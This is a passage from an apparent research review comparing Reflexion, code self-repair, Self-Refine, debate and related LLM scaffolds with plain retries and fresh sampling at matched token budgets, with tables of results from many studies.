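| Bai and colleagues | HotpotQA, GPT-4o mini | 50% | 49% | Yes, up to five | Yes |

The gain is 7 to 12 points in the first four rows and close to zero in the last two. On HotpotQA, Ozer and colleagues label both scores as fifth-trial results, but they describe retries only for the agent that reflects. On HumanEval, GPT-4 wrote one program in the baseline and up to two with Reflexion. Ozer and colleagues also describe running each program against the hidden grading tests. If those results triggered the retry, Reflexion had oracle feedback as well.

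Reflection may still have helped on HumanEval. One reflection and retry fixed 42% of the baseline's failures, whereas warming in the runs by Kapoor and colleagues fixed only 30% to 35% of a single call's failures with up to four retries. This comparison is only suggestive because the model versions and tests differ. A plain second attempt in the MAR experiment would have settled the question.

Unlike Reflexion, Kadu and Krishnan's agent reflected during a single attempt instead of between attempts, and its prompt contained no worked examples. With GPT-5, it also made about 25 more calls than the baseline, so its 6.7-point gain could come from the reflections, the extra compute, or both.

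Bai and colleagues matched the conditions more carefully. Reflexion and plain retry shared a first attempt on each task, so neither could gain from a luckier start. After a failure, both restarted from the same state with the same number of attempts left, and both stopped at the first success. Only Reflexion carried text from one attempt to the next.

On ALFWorld, the first attempt succeeded in 56.7% of the 134 games. Reflexion's final score was 76.1%, a gain of 19.4 points over the first attempt, but plain retrying gained 17.9 points. Reflexion solved 15 games that retrying missed and missed 13 that retrying solved. The paired standard error is about 4 points, so Reflexion may still have a true benefit of several points over retrying. On HotpotQA, both methods started at 36%. Plain retries fixed 14 of the 64 failures, although they fixed none in the original paper.

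The same study also tested three newer models, with up to six attempts per task, on WebShop and on MiniWoB, a collection of small web-browsing tasks:

| Backbone | MiniWoB, retry | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, retry | WebShop, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 39% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 50% | 46% |

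Reflexion led with two models and trailed with the third on both benchmarks. Its 16-point lead with GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop (95% interval 8 to 25 points) is very unlikely to be chance. That lead also reverses the earlier result from Shinn and colleagues, who stopped their own WebShop test after four trials because the agent showed no improvement and its reflections were unhelpful.

These comparisons give both methods the same number of attempts, but not the same number of tokens. Reflexion uses extra calls to write its notes and longer prompts to read them, so a retry baseline with the same token budget could make more attempts. The baseline would then probably come out ahead on ALFWorld and HotpotQA, where the two methods nearly tie, and Reflexion's lead on WebShop would shrink by an unknown amount.

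### When the notes are wrong

Reflections help an agent avoid repeating a failed attempt exactly. In the ALFWorld runs by Bai and colleagues, about 38% of attempts without reflections repeated an earlier failed sequence of actions, compared with 11% of attempts with them. None of the exact repeats succeeded, so avoiding them is useful, but most of the changed sequences failed too.

Showing the notes less often worked at least as well. When Bai and colleagues randomly hid the notes before a quarter of the ALFWorld retries, the agent solved 81.3% of the games, compared with 76.1% when it always saw them, though the interval for this difference includes zero. With the notes always visible, progress stopped after the third attempt, which suggests that an agent can get stuck on one explanation of its failure.

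*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) found extreme cases of reflections that missed the task in logs of Reflexion on ALFWorld with GPT-3.5. In 16 of the 50 games that needed at least one reflection, the reflections were mostly near-copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections in those 16 games mentioned the task's object. In one game, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections discussed a tomato and a microwave. The prompt included the correct task at the start of every attempt.

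Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 games with the memory erased before each attempt. Two games that had taken seven and eight trials with reflections now took one each. The other 14 remained unsolved after ten attempts, so false notes were not the only obstacle. How much the notes hurt performance overall is hard to tell, because the paper lists a number of trials to success for each of the 16 original games but also counts none of them as solved.

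More specific feedback made the reflections more accurate. When a program extracted the failed actions from the log and added them to the reflection prompt, the share of reflections that named the correct object rose from 0% to 86%. The agent still solved only three of the 16 games, one more than with no memory, because the model lacked the skills to solve the others.

Oracle feedback can mislead the agent. In a HotpotQA example from Ozer and colleagues, the agent answered "Stone Brewing Co.", but the exact-match check rejected this because the answer key had "Stone Brewing". The agent concluded that it had the wrong brewery, kept searching and ran out of actions on its fifth attempt. In a HumanEval example, the function double_the_difference was supposed to add the squares of the positive odd numbers in a list. After a failed attempt, the model wrongly concluded in its reflection that the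 function should double a difference, and it wrote its next program to do that.

Reflections can also leave the underlying error in place. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested eight models on an open-ended task and found that 85% of 567 attempts after reflection repeated the original type of failure. Pass rates still rose for every model, but the reported average after reflection included plain retries, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reflecting.

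### Harder tasks and more specific feedback

The best recent evidence for reflection comes from *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 GPT, Claude and Gemini models on a difficult programming benchmark with detailed feedback. The models had to write programs that solve large planning problems by splitting them into smaller ones. Each program had to run within a minute, use the prescribed method and come within 1% of the best possible result. Another model read the code and explained any departure from the method.

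Of 972 first attempts, 119 failed. The models retried each failure in two ways, either starting afresh or using reflection, which meant diagnosing the failure and revising the program. The second attempt fixed 94 of the 119 failures with reflection and 67 without it. With up to ten attempts, the models solved 970 of 972 with reflection and 963 without it. With reflection, the models therefore needed fewer attempts, but repeated fresh starts eventually solved nearly as many.

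Reflection worked best when the feedback identified the defect. After the judge rejected a program for using the wrong method, the next attempt with reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. Most of reflection's remaining failures occurred when a program's result was too far from the best one, where the feedback was only that it had to improve.

The agents that started over did not receive the judge's explanation or their previous program, so the difference between 94 and 67 fixes includes the value of this information as well as the value of reflecting on it. A third group that received the explanation without writing a diagnosis would have separated the two.

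Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, ran a comparison of this kind on 75 real bugs from Python projects. They collected 181 failed repair attempts by GPT-5.4 mini and retried each one with different information in the prompt:

| Information from the failed attempt | Failures fixed, out of 181 |
|---|---|
| None | 54 |
| A digest of the test results | 64 |
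| A lesson written by the model | 67 |
| A shortened transcript | 71 |
| The lesson and the digest | 72 |

All four kinds of information seemed to raise scores by 5 to 10 points, but none of the gains was significant after correction for multiple tests. Retries given a reflection that the model wrote from the transcript scored 1.7 points lower than retries given the transcript itself, with an interval from −8.7 to +4.9, so this comparison shows no benefit from turning the transcript into a reflection. The original Reflexion paper found an 8-point advantage for reflections over the transcript of the previous attempt on HotpotQA, but it used only 100 questions and oracle feedback.

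The lesson was also more expensive. A plain retry cost about $0.021, the transcript added $0.004 and the lesson added $0.009. A dollar bought about 14 repairs with plain retries, 16 with the transcript and 12 with the lesson. These figures cover only the first retry, and further retries would probably fix fewer bugs per dollar because the easier ones would already be fixed. Whether a bug was fixed also depended more on the bug itself than on the choice of memory: 63 of the 181 failures remained unfixed in every condition.

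Some of the apparent benefit disappeared when Ye and colleagues ran each project's full test suite. Retries that had seen the earlier test results broke other parts of the program more often. A benchmark that checks only the original bug would count those repairs as successes.

Formal theorem proving also gives exact feedback, because a proof checker accepts or rejects each attempt and reports the error. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) compared reflection with retries given only an instruction. For a Qwen model, reflection scored 1.2 points higher, with an interval from −1.8 to +4.2. For DeepSeek-Prover, a model built for proofs, every prompt that included the failed proof scored 10 to 13 points lower than the instruction alone.

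One reason may be that a model shown its earlier work tends to reproduce it. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) measured how similar successive programs by small code models were. They were less alike with reflection than when the model was shown its failed program with feedback. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, however, reflection scored 6.1 points lower than starting again from the original task. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the two methods scored about the same, but reflection used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

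## Code repair against fresh samples at equal budget

When a program fails its tests, a scaffold can show the model the program and the error message and ask for a repair. It can also discard the program and draw a fresh sample from the original prompt. The plain retries that beat Reflexion on HumanEval used this second method. On short Python problems, the two methods score about the same at similar budgets, and very small models do better with fresh samples. Repair has its clearest advantage on hard tasks where the error messages contain information the model lacks, such as the rules of an obscure programming language.

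### When a repair is worth its cost

After a first program fails, repairing it is a better use of the next model call than drawing a fresh sample if the repair is more likely to pass. The relevant comparison is the success rate of fresh samples on tasks where the first program failed, which can be far below the model's average score. For example, a model that always solves three quarters of a benchmark's tasks and solves each of the others 20% of the time would score 80%. All its failures would be on the harder tasks, so a repair that works 30% of the time would be better than another fresh sample, even though 30% is well below the model's average.

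A repair usually takes more compute than a fresh sample, because the model has to read the failed program and the error, and often writes an explanation too. If each fresh sample has a 20% chance of success and one repair takes as much compute as three fresh samples, the repair has to succeed more than 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%, of the time to be the better choice.

### The repair tree

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared the two methods at equal numbers of programs. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama on HumanEval and on 300 tasks from APPS, a set of programming problems at introductory, interview and competition level. Their procedure has four steps:

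1. The model writes several independent drafts.
2. A program runs the drafts on the task's tests and stops if one passes.
3. For each failed draft, the model reads the code and the error, explains what went wrong and writes a repaired program. It can do this several times per draft.
4. The task counts as solved if any repaired program passes.

The task branches into drafts, and each draft branches into repairs, forming a tree. With n drafts and m repairs per draft, the tree holds n + nm programs. The baseline is pass@k for fresh samples, with k = n + nm. Both methods use the full set of tests to recognise a success, so neither has an advantage in deciding when to stop.

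For GPT-4 on APPS, the shape of the tree decided which method won:

| Drafts | Repairs per draft | Programs | Pass rate relative to fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 1.05 times |
| 2 | 10 | 22 | 0.97 times |

These are ratios, so 1.05 would mean, for example, a rise from 60% to 63%. For all three models, adding drafts consistently improved repair relative to the baseline, while adding repairs per draft was rarely worth the extra compute.

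Repeated repairs of one draft all start from the same flaws. Suppose that half of all failed drafts are close to a correct solution and each repair of such a draft works 40% of the time, while the other half are beyond repair. Repairing two failed drafts ten times each then produces a correct program 75% of the time, while repairing ten failed drafts once each does so 89% of the time, with half as many repairs. The larger set of drafts is also more likely to include a program that passes without repair.

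At its best setting on APPS, repair with GPT-4 beat fresh samples by 8% in relative terms. The gains were larger on harder problems, reaching 34% for GPT-3.5 at competition level. But only 1.5% of GPT-3.5's repairs passed at that level, compared with 13.7% at introductory level. Repair's advantage therefore grew on hard problems because fresh samples became even less likely to succeed, not because repair became easier. Code Llama, by contrast, benefited less from repair as problems got harder.

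Measuring the budget in programs favours repair, because its explanations don't count towards the total. Olausson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with all generated tokens counted, and the main trends held. When they also ran the calls one at a time and stopped at the first success, repair looked somewhat less useful, especially where fresh samples already did well. Neither version counts the tokens the model reads, and repair uses more of these.

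### Better explanations

Poor explanations seem to be what holds repair back. Olausson and colleagues asked 16 programmers to explain the faults in 40 failed GPT-4 programs, with two people per program. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation, and another 25 from each of two explanations of its own. The share of repairs that passed was:

| Difficulty | GPT-4's explanation | Human explanation |
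|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

GPT-4's explanations were obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases, and the programmers' in 7 of 80. The programmers almost never supplied code, so GPT-4 was not just copying their solutions. But the programmers had read GPT-4's explanations before writing their own, which may have helped them. The competition row covers only six programs.

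GPT-3.5's repairs on APPS also passed more often with explanations from GPT-4, a stronger model, than with its own (11.5% against 4.7%). Neither experiment measures what a scaffold adds to a fixed model, because the extra information comes from a person or another model.

### Newer models

The models in that study date from 2023, and newer ones may understand their errors better. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) tested repair on seven newer models, and it raised every model's HumanEval score by 4.9 to 17.1 points over a single attempt. For four of them, Arimbur also drew five fresh samples per problem, to match the limit for repair of a first draft and up to four repairs.

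| Backbone | Repair, solved | Five fresh samples, solved | Repair, tokens | Fresh samples, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195K | 219K |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112K | 231K |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155K | 255K |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102K | 223K |

Repair matched or beat fresh samples for three of the four models and used 11% to 54% fewer tokens. Arimbur concludes that repair is always more token-efficient and that it becomes more competitive as models improve.

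### The same stopping rule for both methods

The token comparison appears to favor repair because of how each method stopped. Repair stopped as soon as a program passed, so most problems took one call. Fresh sampling seems to have generated all five samples for every problem, even when the first one passed. For Llama 3.3 70B, 231K tokens over 820 samples (five for each of 164 problems) is about 282 tokens per sample, which is plausible for one short problem and its solution.

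Stopping at the first passing sample would not change the score for fresh samples, because a problem counts as solved if any of the five passes, but it would use far fewer tokens. Llama 3.3 70B failed 28 problems on its first attempt, so fresh sampling with early stopping needs at most 164 + 4 × 28 = 276 calls, or about 78K tokens, compared with the 112K that repair used.

The table below repeats this calculation for all four models. The failures and repair tokens are Arimbur's figures, and the rest are estimates derived from the paper's tables.

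| Backbone | First-attempt failures | Most calls needed | Tokens per sample | Fresh samples, estimated tokens | Repair, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 380 | 267 | 101K | 195K |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 276 | 282 | 78K | 112K |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 | 324 | 311 | 101K | 155K |
| Qwen3 32B | 20 | 244 | 272 | 66K | 102K |

With the same stopping rule, fresh sampling would use 31% to 48% fewer tokens than repair for every model, which reverses the paper's conclusion about token use.

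The estimate makes two main assumptions. The first is that an initial sample at temperature 0.8, the setting for fresh samples, fails about as often as the first draft in the repair runs, which used temperature 0. The second is that samples on hard problems are about as long as the average. Both could be somewhat wrong, but either the number of failures or the length of the extra samples would have to more than double before repair needed a smaller budget than fresh sampling. The estimate also overstates the budget for fresh sampling in one respect, because it counts all four extra samples for every problem the model failed at first, and some of those problems would be solved with fewer.

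If the first draft used as many tokens as a fresh sample, the same figures imply that each later repair used about 850 to 1,000 tokens, more than three times as many as a fresh sample. Repair needed fewer calls, 236 in total for the 70B model, but each repair prompt includes the failed program and its error.

Repair still solved four more problems than fresh samples with the 70B model and six more with Scout, but five fewer with the 8B model. Using as many tokens as repair, fresh sampling could make about eight extra attempts on each of the 70B model's 28 failures instead of four, which might be enough to match repair.

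A difference of four problems is also within the variation between runs. Arimbur ran the 70B model twice with the same repair prompt, and after two repairs it had solved 149 problems in one run and 144 in the other. The difference in temperature also complicates the comparison, because it changes the programs as well as how likely a second attempt is to differ.

### What the failed program does to the next attempt

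*Try Again, Don't Look Back* used the same temperature and stopping rule for every kind of retry, which removes both problems. Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes attempted 378 short Python tasks, with up to eight retries after a failure. Some retries used only the original prompt. Others added the failed program, with either the test results or only a notice that it was wrong.

| Model size | Original prompt only | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test results |
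|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% |

Fresh samples scored highest at every model size tested and used the fewest output tokens, although the differences at 7 billion parameters are too small to be significant. Adding test results to the bare notice made no measurable difference. For the smallest model, repair with test results has a naive gain of 12.2 points over a single attempt but scores 6.1 points lower than trying again without the feedback.

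Repair seems to do worse than fresh sampling because the model can see its failed program. When models could see it, 33% to 68% of retries were almost identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh samples. Copying does less harm when the first attempt is nearly right, so the penalty shrinks as models improve. The penalty was 13.8 points for a DeepSeek model that solved 20% of tasks on its first attempt and 1.9 points for a Qwen model that solved 71%.

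Accurate feedback can offset this harm. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, took 290 cases in which a small model had failed a task eight times, and had the model write four more programs with each kind of prompt. Fresh samples solved 26 cases. Showing the failed code alone solved 8, a significant difference. Adding facts from the test run brought the total back to 26, the same as with fresh samples. İşcan matched the output budget but not the input budget, so the repair prompts used more input tokens.

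### Harder programming tasks

Results for small models on short Python tasks may not carry over to stronger models or to harder problems, such as the competitive programming problems in CodeContests. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) let each model write three programs per problem, either independently or in sequence with feedback. Both methods could use the public example tests to choose a program, and hidden tests determined the score.

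| Backbone | Three fresh samples | Up to three attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4o | 25.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained to use feedback | 30.3% | 40.1% |

The first three models gained almost nothing from feedback or did slightly worse with it. The last row uses different weights from the other rows, but both of its columns use the same weights, so the 9.8-point difference is a fair measure of repair in that model. When Gehring and colleagues replaced the real feedback with errors from an unrelated problem, the trained models fixed far fewer programs, which suggests they were using the feedback.

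Reasoning prompts may bring out some of this repair ability without training. In *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024) also allowed three programs per problem on CodeContests. Llama 3.1 405B solved 32.9% of problems with fresh samples and 35.4% with repair. With reasoning prompts, it solved 31.8% and 40.1%. GPT-4o scored 4.5 points lower with repair than with fresh samples, but 2.5 points higher when both had reasoning prompts. However, the researchers tailored the repair reasoning prompts to work over several rounds, and they matched only the number of programs and did not count the reasoning text toward the budget.

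They also found a limit on repeated repair similar to the one in the repair tree. With 100 programs and ten final submissions per problem, Llama 3.1 70B did best with at most three attempts in each sequence. Longer sequences left fewer independent starts. More detailed feedback made the programs more alike, which lowered scores at large budgets.

### Unfamiliar languages

Repair does better in recent tests on kernels. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a specialised chip, and it has to be correct and fast. In *KernelBench* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-V3 wrote kernels for graphics processors at three levels of difficulty, with ten calls per task. In five of the six combinations of model and level, repair produced more kernels than fresh sampling did that were correct and ran faster than the standard version.

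That count uses the best of three kinds of feedback for each combination. With execution results as the only feedback, repair led in four combinations, tied in one and lost one by 5% to 14%. The best-known result, DeepSeek-R1's rise from 36% to 72%, is a naive gain, because R1's provider offered no temperature setting and the researchers drew no repeated samples from it.

*JAXBench* (Tschand, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest advantage for repair. Gemini 3 Flash wrote kernels for Google's TPU chips in Pallas, a language that rarely appears in training data. With 144 fresh samples per task, it produced a correct kernel for 13 of 50 tasks. With the same number of programs split into 18 independent repair sequences of eight attempts, it succeeded on 32. A gap of 19 tasks is very unlikely to be due to chance.

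Of the fresh samples, 99.7% failed to compile or crashed, mainly because the model invented Pallas functions or misused real ones. An error message identifies such a mistake directly, whereas a fresh sample is likely to repeat it. Arimbur found a similar pattern on HumanEval, where models eventually repaired about 77% of programs that used an undefined name but only about 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer.

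The JAXBench comparison gives repair and fresh sampling the same number of programs, not the same number of tokens. Each repair prompt included the previous program and up to 40 lines of output, so fresh sampling could have made more attempts for the same money. The 18 separate sequences also gave repair plenty of variety, which fits the finding that repair works best with many independent drafts.

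The better method can differ from one task to the next. *LLM4LLM* (2026) describes two kernel problems that GPT-5.4 attempted both with ten samples and with ten rounds of repair. On one, sampling produced a design 5.76 times faster than the standard version, while repair produced a less ambitious design. On the other, the best sample was slower than the standard version, while repair turned a faulty program into one that was 1.21 times faster. *CodeRescue* (2026) makes the choice after each failure, using a router that picks a local repair, a fresh plan or a stronger model within a cost limit.

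### Feedback that could have been in the first prompt

Documentation helped more than error messages on the Pallas tasks. When Tschand and colleagues included a guide to the chip and the language in every repair prompt, the number of tasks solved rose from 32 to 48. They did not include the guide in the prompts for fresh samples, so it is unclear how much of repair's advantage would remain if both methods had it.

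Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, ran a comparison of this kind on another task. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote programs for a simulated robot arm that had to lift and stack cubes. After a failure, the simulator reset the scene and the model had up to five retries. Some prompts added short advice, such as an instruction to grasp the object before lifting it. All the methods started from the same 252 failures:

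| What the retry prompt added | Failures fixed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.3% |
| Advice chosen for this failure | 85.3% |
| Advice chosen for a different failure | 86.1% |
| The same advice for every failure on the task | 86.1% |
| The failed program, advice for this failure and a request to edit | 21.4% |

Advice added 17 points to fresh sampling, and most of that gain remained at equal token budgets. But advice about a different failure worked just as well, so the benefit seems to come from general guidance about the task. Asking the model to edit its failed program did far worse than asking it to start again, although the two requests were also worded differently.

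General guidance can also be given before the model fails. In a separate test on 700 new scenes, putting the fixed advice in the first prompt, along with a small change to the instructions, raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%. After six attempts, this version had solved 92.4% of the scenes, compared with 89.6% when the model received advice matched to each failure. The difference is not significant, but the version with advice from the start used fewer tokens per solved scene.

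Bad advice can make repair worse than a plain retry, even when the scaffold detects the failure correctly. In one task, the robot had to pick up a nut by its rim, but the standard advice after a failed grasp was to hold the object at its centre. Retries fixed 82.5% of failures with that advice and 97.5% without it.

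## Reasoning methods compared at equal token cost

Code repair can use test results, but most reasoning questions come with no way to check an answer. Many scaffolds therefore rely on the model's own judgement and have it plan, criticise its draft, choose among its answers or debate with copies of itself. At equal token cost, these methods seldom beat repeated sampling with a majority vote. In 36 comparisons on small models, Mirzaei found no method that was reliably better. Ten comparisons showed a method doing reliably worse, and in all ten the method had the model review its own work. Judging their own answers hurts larger models less, but there is little evidence that it helps them more than extra samples would.

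### The methods and their costs

Five methods recur in these comparisons:

- In Self-Refine, the model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, often for several rounds.
- In Best-of-N with self-selection, the model answers N times independently, then reads all the answers and picks one.
- Plan-and-Solve is a single call whose prompt asks the model to devise a plan and then carry it out.
- In Tree of Thoughts, the model proposes several possible next steps, rates them and continues from the most promising. It can go back when a branch fails.
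- In multi-agent debate, several copies of the model answer, read one another's answers and revise their own. A vote or a further call settles the final answer.

The methods differ greatly in how many tokens they generate. With the smallest model on GSM8K, Mirzaei counted 292 generated tokens per question for one chain of thought, 319 for Plan-and-Solve, 1,784 for Self-Refine, 2,369 for Best-of-N and 2,539 for debate.

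### The first broad test

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, compared seven strategies using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three open models. The strategies were self-consistency, debate, Reflexion, Plan-and-Solve, Tree of Thoughts and two related prompting methods. Each had the same limit of 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question, counting both input and output. That allowed 20 samples for self-consistency, three rounds among six agents for debate, and ten attempts with nine reflections for Reflexion.

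Self-consistency beat debate and Reflexion on four of five question sets and roughly matched them on the fifth, HotpotQA. Plan-and-Solve beat ordinary self-consistency on HotpotQA, but only when it also used repeated sampling and a vote.

The first round of a six-agent debate is the same as a six-sample vote, so the two methods have identical scores up to the sixth call. After that, debate improved more slowly than sampling, and each round used more tokens because every agent had to read the others' answers. The agents' answers also became less varied with each round, which makes a shared mistake harder to outvote.

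Tree of Thoughts was the main exception. With GPT-4, it won by a wide margin on Game of 24 at equal budgets, but with GPT-3.5 it scored well below the vote. Accuracy fell steeply when random choices replaced the model's ratings of its own steps. A cheaper model could do the rating with a small loss in accuracy. GPT-4 solved 76% of the puzzles for $160 when it rated its own steps, and 72% for $34 when GPT-3.5 rated them.

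Majority voting is a weak baseline for the Game of 24, because different expressions can make 24 and simple arithmetic can check each one. Plain retries with a success signal, which Potamitis and Arora tested, are a stronger baseline.

Wang, Jain and colleagues also asked GPT-4 whether its own answers were correct:

| Benchmark | Right answers it accepted | Wrong answers it rejected |
|---|---|---|
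| GSM8K | 99.2% | 15.6% |
| MATH | 91.1% | 46.1% |
| TheoremQA (university-level mathematics) | 94.5% | 23.2% |
| HotpotQA | 99.4% | 2.9% |
| CommonSenseQA | 98.7% | 6.0% |

GPT-4 approved nearly every answer, so a method that acts only on a negative verdict would miss most errors. Weighting the votes by GPT-4's confidence in each answer beat an unweighted vote on the two main mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH, but did worse on the other three datasets.

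The study used only 100 questions per dataset and reported no confidence intervals or significance tests, so many of its smaller differences could be due to chance. Because the methods shared a cap rather than a fixed budget, they did not all use the same number of tokens.

### Matching each method's own cost

Mirzaei repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. He tested seven methods on each of the two smaller models and four on the largest, for a total of 36 comparisons across the two benchmarks. Each comparison used the curve of accuracy against token count described earlier. The curve has points only for whole numbers of samples, so Mirzaei estimated the vote's accuracy at a method's exact token count from a straight line between the two nearest points. He computed a 95% interval for each difference with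 a paired bootstrap, resampling the 150 questions 10,000 times, and applied the Holm correction across the methods tested on the same model and benchmark.

For example, Self-Refine with the 3B model generated 1,436 tokens per GSM8K question, enough for 4.8 ordinary chains. A straight line between the curve's scores for four and six samples gives about 88% at that token count. Self-Refine scored 83.3%, so its matched gain was −4.7 points, with an interval from −8.5 to −1.3. The straight line slightly favours the method being tested, because the true curve lies above it.

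The table shows all the matched gains in percentage points. Bold marks those that remained significant after correction.

| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy chain | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Plan-and-Solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | – | – |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | – | – |
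| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | – | – |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | **−4.7** | −5.1 | **−3.6** | **−6.3** |
| Reflexion, forced to retry | −5.0 | **−9.0** | **−5.3** | −4.2 | **−5.5** | **−10.1** |
| Best-of-N | **−7.7** | **−8.1** | −4.9 | **−14.1** | −2.6 | −2.4 |

In 36 comparisons with sampling, no method was significantly better, and ten results were significantly worse. The other 26 were inconclusive, and many of their intervals include a benefit of several points. Under a stricter correction across all comparisons, only the losses of 14.1 and 10.1 points remain significant.

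The last three methods, in which the model reviews or judges its own work, have negative results in all 18 comparisons. This is strong evidence of a pattern, but weaker than 18 independent results would be, because the methods share questions and baseline samples. Mirzaei also chose this grouping after seeing some of the results.

The largest positive results probably reflect the temperature difference described earlier. With the 3B model on MATH-500, Plan-and-Solve beat the vote by 4.9 points, but a plain greedy chain, also at temperature 0, beat the vote by 5.7. Plan-and-Solve scored below the greedy chain in all four settings, so planning itself showed no benefit.

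### Where the naive gains went

Debate with the 3B model on GSM8K is a good example of a naive gain that disappears. It scored 86.7%, compared with 83.3% for one greedy chain, but sampling at the same cost scored 89.0%. The accounting identity gives:

**naive gain of 3.4 = 5.7 from extra compute − 2.3 from debate**

A paper that compared debate with a single chain could report a 3-point improvement from debate, even though using the same number of tokens without debate would have produced a larger improvement. The interval for the effect of debate at equal token count runs from −6.5 to +1.7, so debate may have helped slightly or hurt considerably.

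Self-Refine showed no gain over one greedy chain, even before matching token cost. Its accuracy was exactly the same in five of the six settings and 2.6 points lower in the sixth, while it used about five to six times as many tokens. The repeated exact ties are more likely to mean that the rewrites rarely changed an answer than that corrections and new mistakes cancelled out. Self-Refine's deficit in the table is therefore mostly the improvement that sampling would have produced with the same tokens.

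Forced reflection was somewhat more harmful. It never scored above the greedy chain, and with the 7B model on MATH-500 its score fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

### Counting answers or judging them

Best-of-N allows a cleaner test. Mirzaei compared the answer that the model picked with the most common answer among the same eight samples:

| Backbone and benchmark | Model's choice | Majority vote | Difference | Questions on which they disagreed |
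|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 | 30 of 150 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 | 55 of 150 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 | 17 of 150 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 | 48 of 150 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 | 8 of 150 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 | 24 of 150 |

Counting votes was significantly better in all four settings with the smaller models. At 7B, both intervals for the difference include zero. The methods used identical samples, so neither temperature nor candidate quality can explain the differences. Counting votes also uses fewer tokens because it needs no final model call.

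The gap narrowed at 7B mainly because the model agreed with the majority answer more often. When the model and the majority disagreed and one of them was right, the 3B model was right in 4 of 42 cases and the 7B model in 3 of 11. The model's judgment is more accurate than majority voting only if it is right in more than half of these cases. Eleven cases are too few to show whether larger models are approaching that threshold.

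Part of the problem was position bias. The 1.5B model picked the first candidate about three quarters of the time. Mirzaei did not try scoring each answer separately, which might work better. However, *V1* (2026) found that, at equal budgets, models verified their own solutions better by comparing them in pairs than by scoring them one at a time.

### Reflexion without reflection

The standard version of Reflexion never retried with the 1.5B model, because the model approved all 300 of its answers across the two benchmarks, including more than 100 wrong ones. Reflexion still appeared to be one of the better methods, scoring 74.0% on GSM8K with only 323 tokens per question, compared with 72.0% for the greedy chain.

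The same code behaved differently with the 3B model. It retried on 23% of GSM8K questions and 69% of MATH-500 questions, and its token use on MATH-500 rose to 2,592. Two experiments with the same scaffold can therefore test quite different procedures. The wording of the question about correctness probably affects the retry rate too, which is why Mirzaei added the version that always retries.

### Limits of the small-model results

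Mirzaei tested only small models on mathematics, with one untuned prompt per method. Self-Refine was designed largely for open-ended writing, where a critique can improve a draft in many ways and there is no majority answer to count, so the results are weak evidence about that use. Counting only output tokens, however, favours the methods that lost.

The confidence intervals account for variation from the choice of questions but not for random variation between runs. Sampling, Best-of-N and debate each ran only once, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

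On MATH-500, a limit of 1,024 tokens per call also cut off at least 10% of answers from single-answer methods, and the program marked them wrong. Voting lost fewer than 1%, because only some of its samples had to finish. On the questions that every method completed, Best-of-N with the 7B model went from 2.4 points below voting to 2.7 above it, and Plan-and-Solve with the 3B model led by 8.5 points, both significant leads. These questions are easier than average, so this analysis isn't clearly fairer, but it shows that the finding that no method won depends on how the study treats unfinished answers.

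Such comparisons are easy to get wrong. Mirzaei caught two faults and fixed them before calculating the final results. The server had rejected 151 Best-of-N requests because their eight solutions were too long to fit in one prompt. With the 1.5B model on MATH-500, the remaining questions were much easier, and the greedy chain scored 67.9% on them, compared with 47.3% on the full set. The analysis program had also scored Best-of-N by majority vote instead of by the model's choice, which made the method look equal to the baseline.

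### Several agents on one thinking budget

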